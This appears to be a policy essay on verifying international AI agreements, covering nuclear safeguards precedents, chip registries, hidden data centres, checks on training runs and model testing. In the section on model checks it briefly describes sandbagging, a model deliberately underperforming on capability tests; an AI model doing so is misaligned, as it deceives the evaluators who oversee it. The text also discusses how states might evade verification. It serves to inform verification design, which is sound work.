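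Regressions published in 2024 used the IAEA's annual figures from 1980 to 2022 to test what had reduced inspection effort, measured in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. Of the three innovations tested, only integrated safeguards were linked to a clear reduction, of about 176 person-days a year for each additional state under them. Each additional state with an Additional Protocol was linked to an increase of similar size, which fits the idea that extra scrutiny comes first and reductions in effort come later.

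Voluntary funding made no clear difference. Remote data links were associated with slightly more inspection days, although the IAEA had estimated that they saved about 277 days in 2010. Inspectors may have used the saved time for other work in the field, or the IAEA may have installed more links where its workload was growing anyway.

The estimated saving from integrated safeguards, 176 days per state, is too large to take literally. IAEA staff spent an average of only 75 days in the field per state in 2023, including travel and rest, so most states don't have that many days to save. The numbers of states with Additional Protocols and with integrated safeguards both rose over the same period, and 43 years of data are not enough to separate their effects cleanly. When the analysis counted inspections instead of days, integrated safeguards had a significant effect only in versions that left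 out the main causes of extra work. A 2004 estimate of the total saving, about 5% of inspection days, is more plausible.

There may also be few savings left from extending integrated safeguards to more states. In 2022, 37 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol but no integrated safeguards. Only 11 of them had significant nuclear activities, and the other 26 already received few visits.

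The lighter regime also requires the IAEA to be confident that it would notice a secret plant, though not that the government is honest. If it would miss such a plant, it may have reduced its checks on declared fuel in a state that could use that fuel there. The United States made a similar judgment when it stopped monitoring the Votkinsk factory. For AI, such confidence might take longer to build or go out of date sooner, because a data centre can replace its chips within a few years.

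### Money beside the cost of arming

Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for monitoring as negligible beside the cost of arming. The figures support this for two nuclear powers. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of expanding US nuclear forces to the limits of the 1991 START treaty. ExecutiveGov's *CBO* reports a one-time cost of $410–439 billion plus $24–28 billion a year, in 2020 dollars (CBO 2020). The yearly amount alone is more than a hundred times what the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2023.

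That comparison uses an expensive option, in which the United States buys many new missiles, submarines and bombers. Putting more warheads on existing missiles would cost far less, but even a small fraction of the larger sum would pay for a great many inspections.

Even a treaty that saves money overall can raise costs at first. Before START and the CFE Treaty took effect, the CBO expected their long-run savings to substantially exceed the costs of verification and compliance. But it thought net costs might rise in the first year or two, because the government would have to prepare sites and set up inspections before it could save much on weapons.

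Coe and Vaynman's assumption works best when the government paying for inspections would otherwise pay for weapons. This is true of two rivals but not of most members of a large treaty. Most of the 190 states under safeguards would not build nuclear weapons if inspections stopped, so their finance ministries weigh IAEA dues against spending on hospitals and roads rather than the cost of an arms race.

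As a result, the budget stays small even when more inspections would be worth the money. In the 1980s a group of large contributors, the Geneva Group, began pressing UN bodies to hold their budgets level after inflation. The policy later became zero nominal growth, which allows nothing for inflation. The IAEA's 2026–2027 budget follows the stricter rule, which leaves it €51 million short of the original proposal over two years. The agency had found only €4.4 million in savings.

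In May 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, noted that the plan for 2027 meant a second reduction of 3.8%. After both reductions, the agency could buy about 7% less than in 2025. If it cut verification in proportion, it would lose about 215 of its 3,000 yearly checks.

With a fixed budget, extra work in one country also leaves less for others. The IAEA set up a special office to verify the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and staffed it mostly from elsewhere in its safeguards department, without permanently replacing the people who moved. So money is unlikely to stop two rivals from agreeing to inspections, but it limits what a common inspectorate can check after everyone has signed.

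### Hiring people who understand AI

An inspectorate needs many people besides inspectors. The IAEA reports a core group of more than 275 inspectors, while Borchers gives 350 in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Carlson and Tilemann's figure of 800 appears to include everyone who works on safeguards. The agency has 848 staff in total, or roughly two or three for each inspector. A core group of 275 would average only 52 days each in the field per year. At these rates, an AI inspectorate with 100 inspectors might need 250 to 300 staff and provide about 5,000 days of field work a year.

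Pay could be a more serious problem than the number of inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million. Salaries for 100 inspectors would total about $10.5 million a year at the middle of the inspectors' range and $50–300 million at the engineers' rates. The upper figure is well above the IAEA's entire safeguards budget.

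However, most of the work would not need such people. Technicians can count chips and check seals, and electrical engineers can tell whether a building's power use fits its declared equipment. Senior machine-learning engineers would mainly judge what a training run was doing. If ten of the 100 inspectors earned $1 million each and the rest earned ordinary inspectors' pay, salaries would come to about $20 million. That is about 0.2% of the $8.7 billion cost of the chips they would inspect (290,000 at $30,000 each).

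The governments could easily afford this, but an international organisation may find it hard to pay a few specialists ten times as much as their colleagues. International salaries are usually free of national income tax, which narrows the gap a little. Some engineers would accept lower pay for work they thought important, but relying on finding enough of them would be risky.

Two governments could borrow experts from their own agencies and companies instead. This would solve the pay problem, but an engineer from one AI company would be inspecting a competitor. A common inspectorate would have a similar difficulty when its inspectors left, because many would go to work for companies they had inspected and take with them what they had learned about rivals. The OPCW limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. They also expect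 AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need constant retraining. Short appointments might keep the inspectorate's knowledge more current, but they would also make departures more frequent.

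## Verifying AI computing and models between two governments

Daley tests ideas about AI verification on a deliberately demanding agreement. Neither the United States nor China could allow a training run above a compute threshold without declaring it in advance and letting the other side monitor it. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was about to train, but would not limit how capable a model could become. It would still do more than the incident channel proposed in September, which Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* as a way to report AI incidents that threaten national security.

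Daley assumes that both governments expect to keep developing AI and that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that thought its lead would be decisive would have little reason to announce its training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training. Both agreements need similar checks, but an undetected run would do more damage under the stricter one because the honest side would have limited its training.

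Daley gives the monitoring to a secretariat that the two governments run together. National law would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if the two did not match. A joint secretariat is unusual for a two-party treaty, though Argentina and Brazil did something similar. A likely reason for using one is that chip records reveal more than a warhead count does, so a government would rather show them to a small joint staff than to a rival's officials. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, notes that a third party is easier to trust, but takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major state.

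Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm four things: that developers describe their declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that declared clusters do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheating state could do half of a forbidden run in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at about half the overall threshold.

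The means of checking differ mainly in how much access they need. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods:

| Access needed | Methods | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| None | satellite and heat images, power data, customs records, financial records, whistleblowers | large sites, unusual purchases, and sometimes a violation that an insider reports |
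| Entry to sites | inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | number and type of chips, factory output, records of training |
| Agreed rules on chip design | chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses | where chips are and some of what they do |

### Counting the chips

Each government would first declare where its AI chips are and list their serial numbers. Inspectors would visit the data centres, check a random sample of chips against the list, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately if they let inspectors in.

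The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. Suppose a country declares a million chips, and 2,900 of them are missing from their declared locations. The missing chips are enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If inspectors pick 800 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 90% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

One missing chip is weak evidence of cheating, however, because chips fail and clerks make mistakes. If honest errors put 0.5% of chips in the wrong place, inspectors would find about four discrepancies in the sample from an honest country and about six in the sample from the cheating one. They would have to follow up each discrepancy, and they could learn little from the total unless the register were very accurate.

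The first declaration would be the hardest to check. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. China might also have to declare chips that reached it in breach of American export controls. Without an amnesty, China would have a reason to leave those chips out even if it intended to comply with everything else.

New chips are easier to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

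Chips might eventually report their own locations. A server sends a chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

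Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips secure enough for verification are at least two years away. A separate device attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips to install it, but it could reduce the number of later visits.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Satellites can show large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat without anyone entering the country. Power data can put an upper limit on how much computation a site could do. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site drawing 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 chips. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of that speed, together they could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. But neither the images nor the power data would reliably show whether the chips were training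 a new model or answering customers' questions.

A state can also disguise a site, or spread the work over many small ones. A 400-megawatt cluster would be hard to overlook, but it could resemble ordinary industry if it were split into a hundred 4-megawatt sites. Whether this works depends on how efficiently developers can train one model across distant sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will lose very little efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres too.

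Researchers disagree about how much to rely on outside observation. Wasil and colleagues call it a valuable starting point, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips, although they think a search for data centres could work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. A site with 50,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the sites that inspectors must find, and satellites could be more useful for an agreement with a higher size threshold.

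People may be the best source of information on hidden sites. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three need little new technology, and governments already have experience with them.

The more people who know about a violation, the more likely it is to leak. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and the one on Google's Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances are probably lower. Baker and colleagues expect human sources to become less useful as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build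 and maintain the data centre.

### Finding out what declared chips are doing

The other three layers are technical, and all need some access to the data centre or its hardware. Security features inside a chip could make it sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Devices on the cables between chips, called network taps, could copy a random sample of the traffic to compare with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors could estimate the total work the chips did.

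The secretariat could then keep accounts of computing time much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Data centre operators would declare what their chips did, inspectors would confirm as much as they could, and analysts would assess whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden run.

A company with 100,000 chips of the kind described above has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If 5% of this time remains unexplained, that leaves 3.6 million chip-hours a month in which to hide a training run. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the company could hide one in two months. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 690 million, which would take 16 years to hide. A country with a million chips could hide the larger run in about 19 months with the same 5% unexplained. A measurement error that seems acceptable when the agreement starts may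 therefore become too large as a country buys more chips.

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors then choose random stretches between copies, rerun them and check whether they get nearly the same result. If 5% of the stretches are false, rerunning 45 gives about a 90% chance of including a false one.

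The amount of computing inspectors need depends on how finely the developer divides the run. If the original used 290,000 chips for 100 days, repeating 45 stretches out of 1,000 would occupy about 13,000 chips for another 100 days. Repeating 45 out of 100,000 would occupy about 130 chips for the same period, although the inspectors' machines would still have to hold the whole model. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheating developer might be able to fake convincing results for work it never did, and the tests for catching such fakes are still incomplete.

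Sometimes inspectors could limit what the chips can do instead of examining the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A slow connection is enough to send text to users, but training a large model across many groups requires sending far more data between them. This arrangement would suit a data centre that claims to run only finished models. Inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that nobody had added faster cables.

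Features inside the chips would give the most direct view of what the chips compute, but they are also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in certain security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

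Wasil and colleagues point to Nvidia graphics chips that could detect and slow down mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By 2022, miners had software that removed the restriction. A government trying to hide a training run would have far more money and skill than most miners.

Verification must be fast as well as accurate. A training run that takes 100 days on 290,000 chips takes about 32 days on 900,000. If inspectors compare records every three months, they may discover the run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. Daley points out that inspectors would then provide information but no warning. The reference agreement therefore needs nearly continuous records and a fast way to raise a complaint.

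### How soon the checks could work

Harack and colleagues think rules on data centre computation cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement, because inspectors with enough access can often do what better technology would do later. But they expect most of the mechanisms they review to need years of research, and they think it is difficult to prove that known chips are not training a large model. Baker and colleagues give no date. They think staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but that a government could probably still get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

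Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about politics. Harack and colleagues want checks that would work even in data centres that armies and intelligence agencies use. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments responding to AI with the urgency the United States showed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Such governments might accept inspectors where they would normally insist on a machine that reveals almost nothing.

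By 2026 engineers had begun to build prototypes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot system for repeating computations, which uses network taps on one rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Such tests are much more informative than a design on paper, but a rack holds dozens of chips, while a run of 10²⁷ operations needs hundreds of thousands. Other designs are at an earlier stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that could be added to existing data centres and invites specialists to point out its flaws.

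*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews seem to fit the first approach, signed computing records the second, and equipment built into data centres the third. The researchers say the three approaches complement each other and rely on mechanisms that vary in maturity. They call for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry, before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

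A government that wanted an agreement immediately would have fewer choices. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Checking that a data centre is switched off is much easier than checking what it is computing, but few governments would accept the cost of a shutdown for long. The reference agreement allows training to continue, so it depends much more on tools that are not ready.

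Some people want this work to go faster. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did such joint testing for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

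Delay also makes verification harder, because developers keep finding methods that need less computing to reach the same capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and detecting smaller training runs, or accept that some powerful models would fall below it. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to watch the newest systems while countries prepare defences against what those systems can do.

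### Why models need separate checks

The reference agreement covers training runs, but a government that receives a warning will want to know what the run produced. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are much harder to track than chips. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors who find one copy can't tell how many others exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitoring those closely. This would help only if nobody had already taken a copy out.

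A developer could give inspectors a weaker version of the model they are supposed to test. To prevent this, inspectors can use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. They can compare the fingerprint of the model they test with that of the model that came out of training or that customers use. This requires trustworthy records from the data centre, so the test depends partly on the earlier checks.

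Even when inspectors have the right model, a test shows only what they got the model to do. A model that carries out a cyberattack during the test clearly has that ability, but if it doesn't, the inspectors may have prompted it poorly or it may have deliberately underperformed. Harack and colleagues list this underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open problems. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were present. If the test finds nothing, there is still a 29% chance that the model has it.

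A model's abilities can also grow after the test. Daley notes that reasoning models can do more when they have more computing time for a problem, without further training. A result therefore applies only to the computing budget and tools used in the test, and inspectors would have to record both. According to MIRI's *Summary*, in 2026 AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

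Tests can also expose both sides' secrets. The developer wants to protect the weights and the methods behind them. The testers want to protect their questions, partly because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. Questions about biological weapons might also reveal which steps a government's experts consider most important. Either side therefore risks losing its secrets if it sends them to the other.

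### A test facility that neither side controls alone

Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" for this kind of work. Harack and colleagues propose a "mutually verified data center" and consider putting one on neutral ground. The idea resembles the information barriers engineers designed to check nuclear warheads.

If American inspectors wanted to test a Chinese model, the United States would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the result. China would control the room around them to make sure nothing leaked. Chinese staff could block radio signals, watch the inspectors' screens and search people for storage devices as they left. Both governments would approve the testing program beforehand.

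China would then load the encrypted model, and the United States would load its questions. The program would check the model's fingerprint, run the tests and release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. A thousand pass-or-fail answers would contain 1,000 bits of information, compared with 16 trillion bits in a 2-terabyte model. Nobody could steal the weights that way, but a single answer could still reveal something important, such as the model's ability to break into a certain kind of computer network.

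A program that runs fixed tests leaks the least information, but it can't follow up on a surprising answer. Human testers can, but they need to see more and will remember it. Baker and colleagues mention AI testers as a possible compromise, since the operators could wipe the testers' memory afterwards. But both governments would have to trust the AI tester, which could be as hard as trusting the model it was testing.

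Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", though parts of it already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, using chips that keep data encrypted while they process it. But those partners were cooperating, and chips secure enough for them may not withstand a government trying to steal a rival's best model.

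Choosing the location would be difficult too. A neutral host would bring a third government into a two-party agreement, and that government might spy on the facility or come under pressure from one side. The United States and China could instead build two identical facilities, one in each country. Each country's intelligence services could easily target the facility in its own country, but neither government could close both.

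### Evaluators who already work inside AI companies

The closest existing practice is voluntary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

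These arrangements show that outsiders can work close to secret models, and that a company can protect some information without controlling the whole report. They could also produce people who know how to inspect an AI developer, so that an inspectorate would not have to train them itself.

Inspectors from a rival state would differ from METR, which has no military and does not build competing models. Chinese officials inside Anthropic, or American officials inside a Chinese company, would work for a government that could gain economically and militarily from what they saw, so they could hardly be given an employee's access. They would probably need escorts and an agreed list of rooms and records, as New START inspectors did, and the most sensitive tests would probably be confined to a joint facility.

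A rival government's inspectors would also have to be more suspicious than evaluators invited by a company. A company that invites evaluators usually wants the public to believe their findings, so they can concentrate on how its models behave. The rival's inspectors would have to consider that the company and its government might be deceiving them together. Even with complete access to one company, they would not know whether the army had another cluster elsewhere.

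*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Anyone can already use a public model, so the plan would have revealed much less than inspecting unreleased ones. If two American companies could not quite agree on that, two rival governments will probably need strong protections before they agree to more intrusive inspections.

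### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because AI worsens the trade-off between transparency and security by letting analysts infer more from ordinary data.

A series of reports that all chips are behaving properly might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of faults might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases, this data might help a rival estimate when the next model will be ready. The rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A cautious government therefore has to consider how much future systems might discover in the data, which nobody can predict.

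In Daley's account, an inspected state that fears these inferences could provide less data, leaving the other side less certain about compliance. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement could then cite this uncertainty to demand more access, making the inspected state more worried about spying. Better analysis may recover some of the certainty, but it also makes each piece of data more revealing. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

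This will not happen with every improvement. A better power meter that reported only whether a cluster had exceeded its limit would improve detection and reveal little else. Much of the information that worries Daley also comes from satellites, purchases and published research, which a rival can study without any agreement. A government deciding whether to sign should therefore ask how much the agreement's data would add to what the rival already knows, because refusing to sign protects only that additional information.

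Daley proposes a partial remedy called "filterability". The two governments would specify exactly what each monitoring channel may reveal, test whether repeated questions could extract more, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. The inspected state could audit what the secretariat collected, stored and passed on. In the simplest version, the secretariat might report four times a year that it had found no undeclared run above the threshold, without releasing any of the records.

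Cryptography could support this verification. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, one side can run agreed code on its private data and prove that the result is correct without showing the data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that modern cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The approach has some support in both the United States and China. However, such a proof covers only the data that a government enters, so it can show that the declared chips did the work recorded for them, but not that the government declared every chip.

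Narrow reports also protect secrets best when no violation is suspected. If the secretariat reports a possible violation, the other government will want to know which data centre is involved and what the records show, and the accused government will have to reveal more even if the alarm was false. One false alarm every ten years might be tolerable, but several a year would keep exposing the secrets that the narrow reports were meant to protect. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm, including how much more the accused side must show at each stage.

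It is still uncertain how well filterability would work between hostile states. Daley cites research that reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a determined government. Neither government could audit what the other's intelligence services infer from other sources. Narrow reports can reduce what a rival learns from the agreement, and joint tests could measure by how much, but Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much doubt they could accept.

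## Extending AI verification from two governments to many

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the world's AI computing. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and roughly 18% everywhere else, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records. Ownership is even more lopsided. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

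The remaining 18% is still a lot of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. If 18% of them are outside the two countries, that is about 3.6 million chips, enough for twelve simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ operations each. A developer that found its home country's rules too strict could rent some of these chips. The two governments therefore have a reason to bring in other states, but some states would help much more than others.

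### What each kind of state adds

A government may have influence over AI computing because a company is headquartered in its territory or because the work takes place there. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 47 countries and territories and found that the location of the headquarters and the location of the work often differ. Swiss companies hold nine of the supply chain positions they recorded, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. For verification, the state where a company is headquartered may be able to order it to hand over records, while the state where the work takes place can let inspectors in. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself gives a government control.

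A state that trains leading models adds the most verification work, because its data centres need the full set of checks and it has both secrets to protect and the skill to cheat. It also changes the politics, because each of the three leading states would have to consider what the other two might tell each other.

A state that makes chips or chip-making equipment can make verification easier. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only three companies make that memory, two in South Korea and one in the United States, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI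 supply chain have one to three.

Inspectors can use these bottlenecks to check one company's figures against another's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that memory makers report selling 60 million memory units for AI chips, and each chip needs six. Chipmakers should then have produced about 10 million chips. If they declare only 9 million, inspectors can ask about the missing million before visiting any data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* works in the other direction: it uses chip sales to estimate how much memory, packaging and silicon wafer supply the chips would have used, then compares the result with industry estimates of supply. The check is stronger when the companies are in different countries, since several governments would have to agree to falsify the records.

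China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, so the two could hardly sign the same treaty. But the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades although Taiwan isn't a member, so a side agreement might work for AI too. China also makes its own AI chips, which wouldn't show up in Taiwanese or Korean records. These chips matter little for now, because Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Inspectors would still have to count chips at Chinese factories.

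When a state that hosts large data centres for others joins an agreement, the agreement has to cover computers whose users may be anywhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their computing from cloud companies, and Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) describes Chinese models running on American chips. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in a Gulf state and rents it to a Chinese developer. The United States could demand the owner's records and China could question the developer, but only the host could let inspectors in. The host could also require its cloud companies to check that a developer has announced a large training run before renting it the chips, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes.

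Hosts may have a commercial reason to join. In a World Bank paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%. Buyers therefore care more about stable rules and trustworthy data protection than about cheap power. Lokshin does not discuss treaty inspections, but a host that accepted them might find it easier to buy advanced chips and attract customers.

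Most states have no leading developer, no advanced chip factory and no large AI data centre. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two countries control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). A state with none of this infrastructure would have almost nothing to declare. It could still promise not to host a hidden site, and its customs records might help with verification. But admitting it would add another vote and another government that might leak secrets, and it would probably want something in return for joining. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members partly by helping them with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry. An AI agency could offer computing time or training.

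### Two, six and sixty parties compared

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A large data centre here means one that draws more than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate that with about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI compute. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, including many not used for AI.

Party A has 200 large data centres and party B has 40. The next four parties have 10 each, the 14 after them have 5 each, and the last 40 have none. That makes 240 sites with two parties, 280 with six and 350 with sixty.

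The table compares full reciprocal inspection, a common inspectorate, and a tiered system. In the tiered system, A and B inspect each other, and a common inspectorate covers everyone else. The inspectorate also checks a tenth of A's and B's sites, so that the other parties needn't rely entirely on the word of two rivals. With only two parties, the tiered system is the same as reciprocal inspection.

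Each inspecting body makes two visits a year to every site it inspects, and each visit takes 20 inspector-days (five people for four days, including travel). Each inspector spends 50 days a year in the field and has one analyst, who also sees sensitive data. A body has a 1% chance a year of raising a false alarm at each site it inspects. The table counts an inspecting relationship only if the inspected party has a large data centre.

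| | 2 parties | 6 parties | 60 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large data centres** | 240 | 280 | 350 |
| **Inspecting relationships** | | | |
| Reciprocal | 2 | 30 | 1,180 |
| Common | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Tiered | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| **Inspector-days a year** | | | |
| Reciprocal | 9,600 | 56,000 | 826,000 |
| Common | 9,600 | 11,200 | 14,000 |
| Tiered | 9,600 | 12,160 | 14,960 |
| **False alarms a year** | | | |
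| Reciprocal | 2.4 | 14 | 207 |
| Common | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Tiered | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| **People who see sensitive data** | | | |
| Reciprocal | 384 | 2,240 | 33,040 |
| Common | 384 | 448 | 560 |
| Tiered | 384 | 486 | 598 |

Going from two parties to sixty raises the common inspectorate's work by 46%, to about as many days as the IAEA spent in the field in 2023. The increase is small because the new parties have few sites. It would be small under any numbers that give A and B most of the data centres, as they have today when measured by compute. But if each of the last 54 parties had 40 sites, the common inspectorate would need 97,600 inspector-days.

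The figures for reciprocal inspection are very large only if every party uses every right it has. Each site would then get 118 visits a year, about one every three days, which no government would accept. If only A and B inspected in the sixty-party treaty, they would need 18,400 inspector-days, 31% more than a common inspectorate would. The case for a common body would then depend less on the labour saved than on whether the other 58 parties would believe A and B.

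The estimate of 207 false alarms also depends on the assumption that inspecting bodies make their mistakes independently. If 59 teams notice the same misplaced server, they will file 59 reports about one problem. The number of separate problems to clear up could therefore be much closer to 3.5 than to 207.

Who has access also matters. With sixty parties and a common inspectorate, 384 international staff would handle data from A's and B's sites. In the tiered system only about 38 would, but A's and B's own officials would see each other's data directly. A government would prefer the tiered system if it mainly feared leaks to the rest of the world, and the common inspectorate if it mainly feared its chief rival and trusted the staff.

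### Which methods work better with more parties

A chip registry, a shared list of chips with their owners and locations, becomes more useful as sellers, buyers and transit states join. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though it may have innocent explanations. If both states and the manufacturer recorded serial numbers, inspectors could ask about particular chips instead of arguing over totals.

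The registry would start with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. 660,000 H100s would be enough for two simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ operations each. A full registry would also attract spies and saboteurs, much as the IAEA's information on Iran's uranium would attract anyone planning an air strike.

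Standard monitoring devices also become more useful as more parties join, because engineers need to design and examine a device only once for every party to use it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on a data centre's connection to the outside world and capture the traffic for later checks. It would monitor a cluster as a whole, so inspectors wouldn't have to attach something to every chip, but it wouldn't help them find undeclared data centres.

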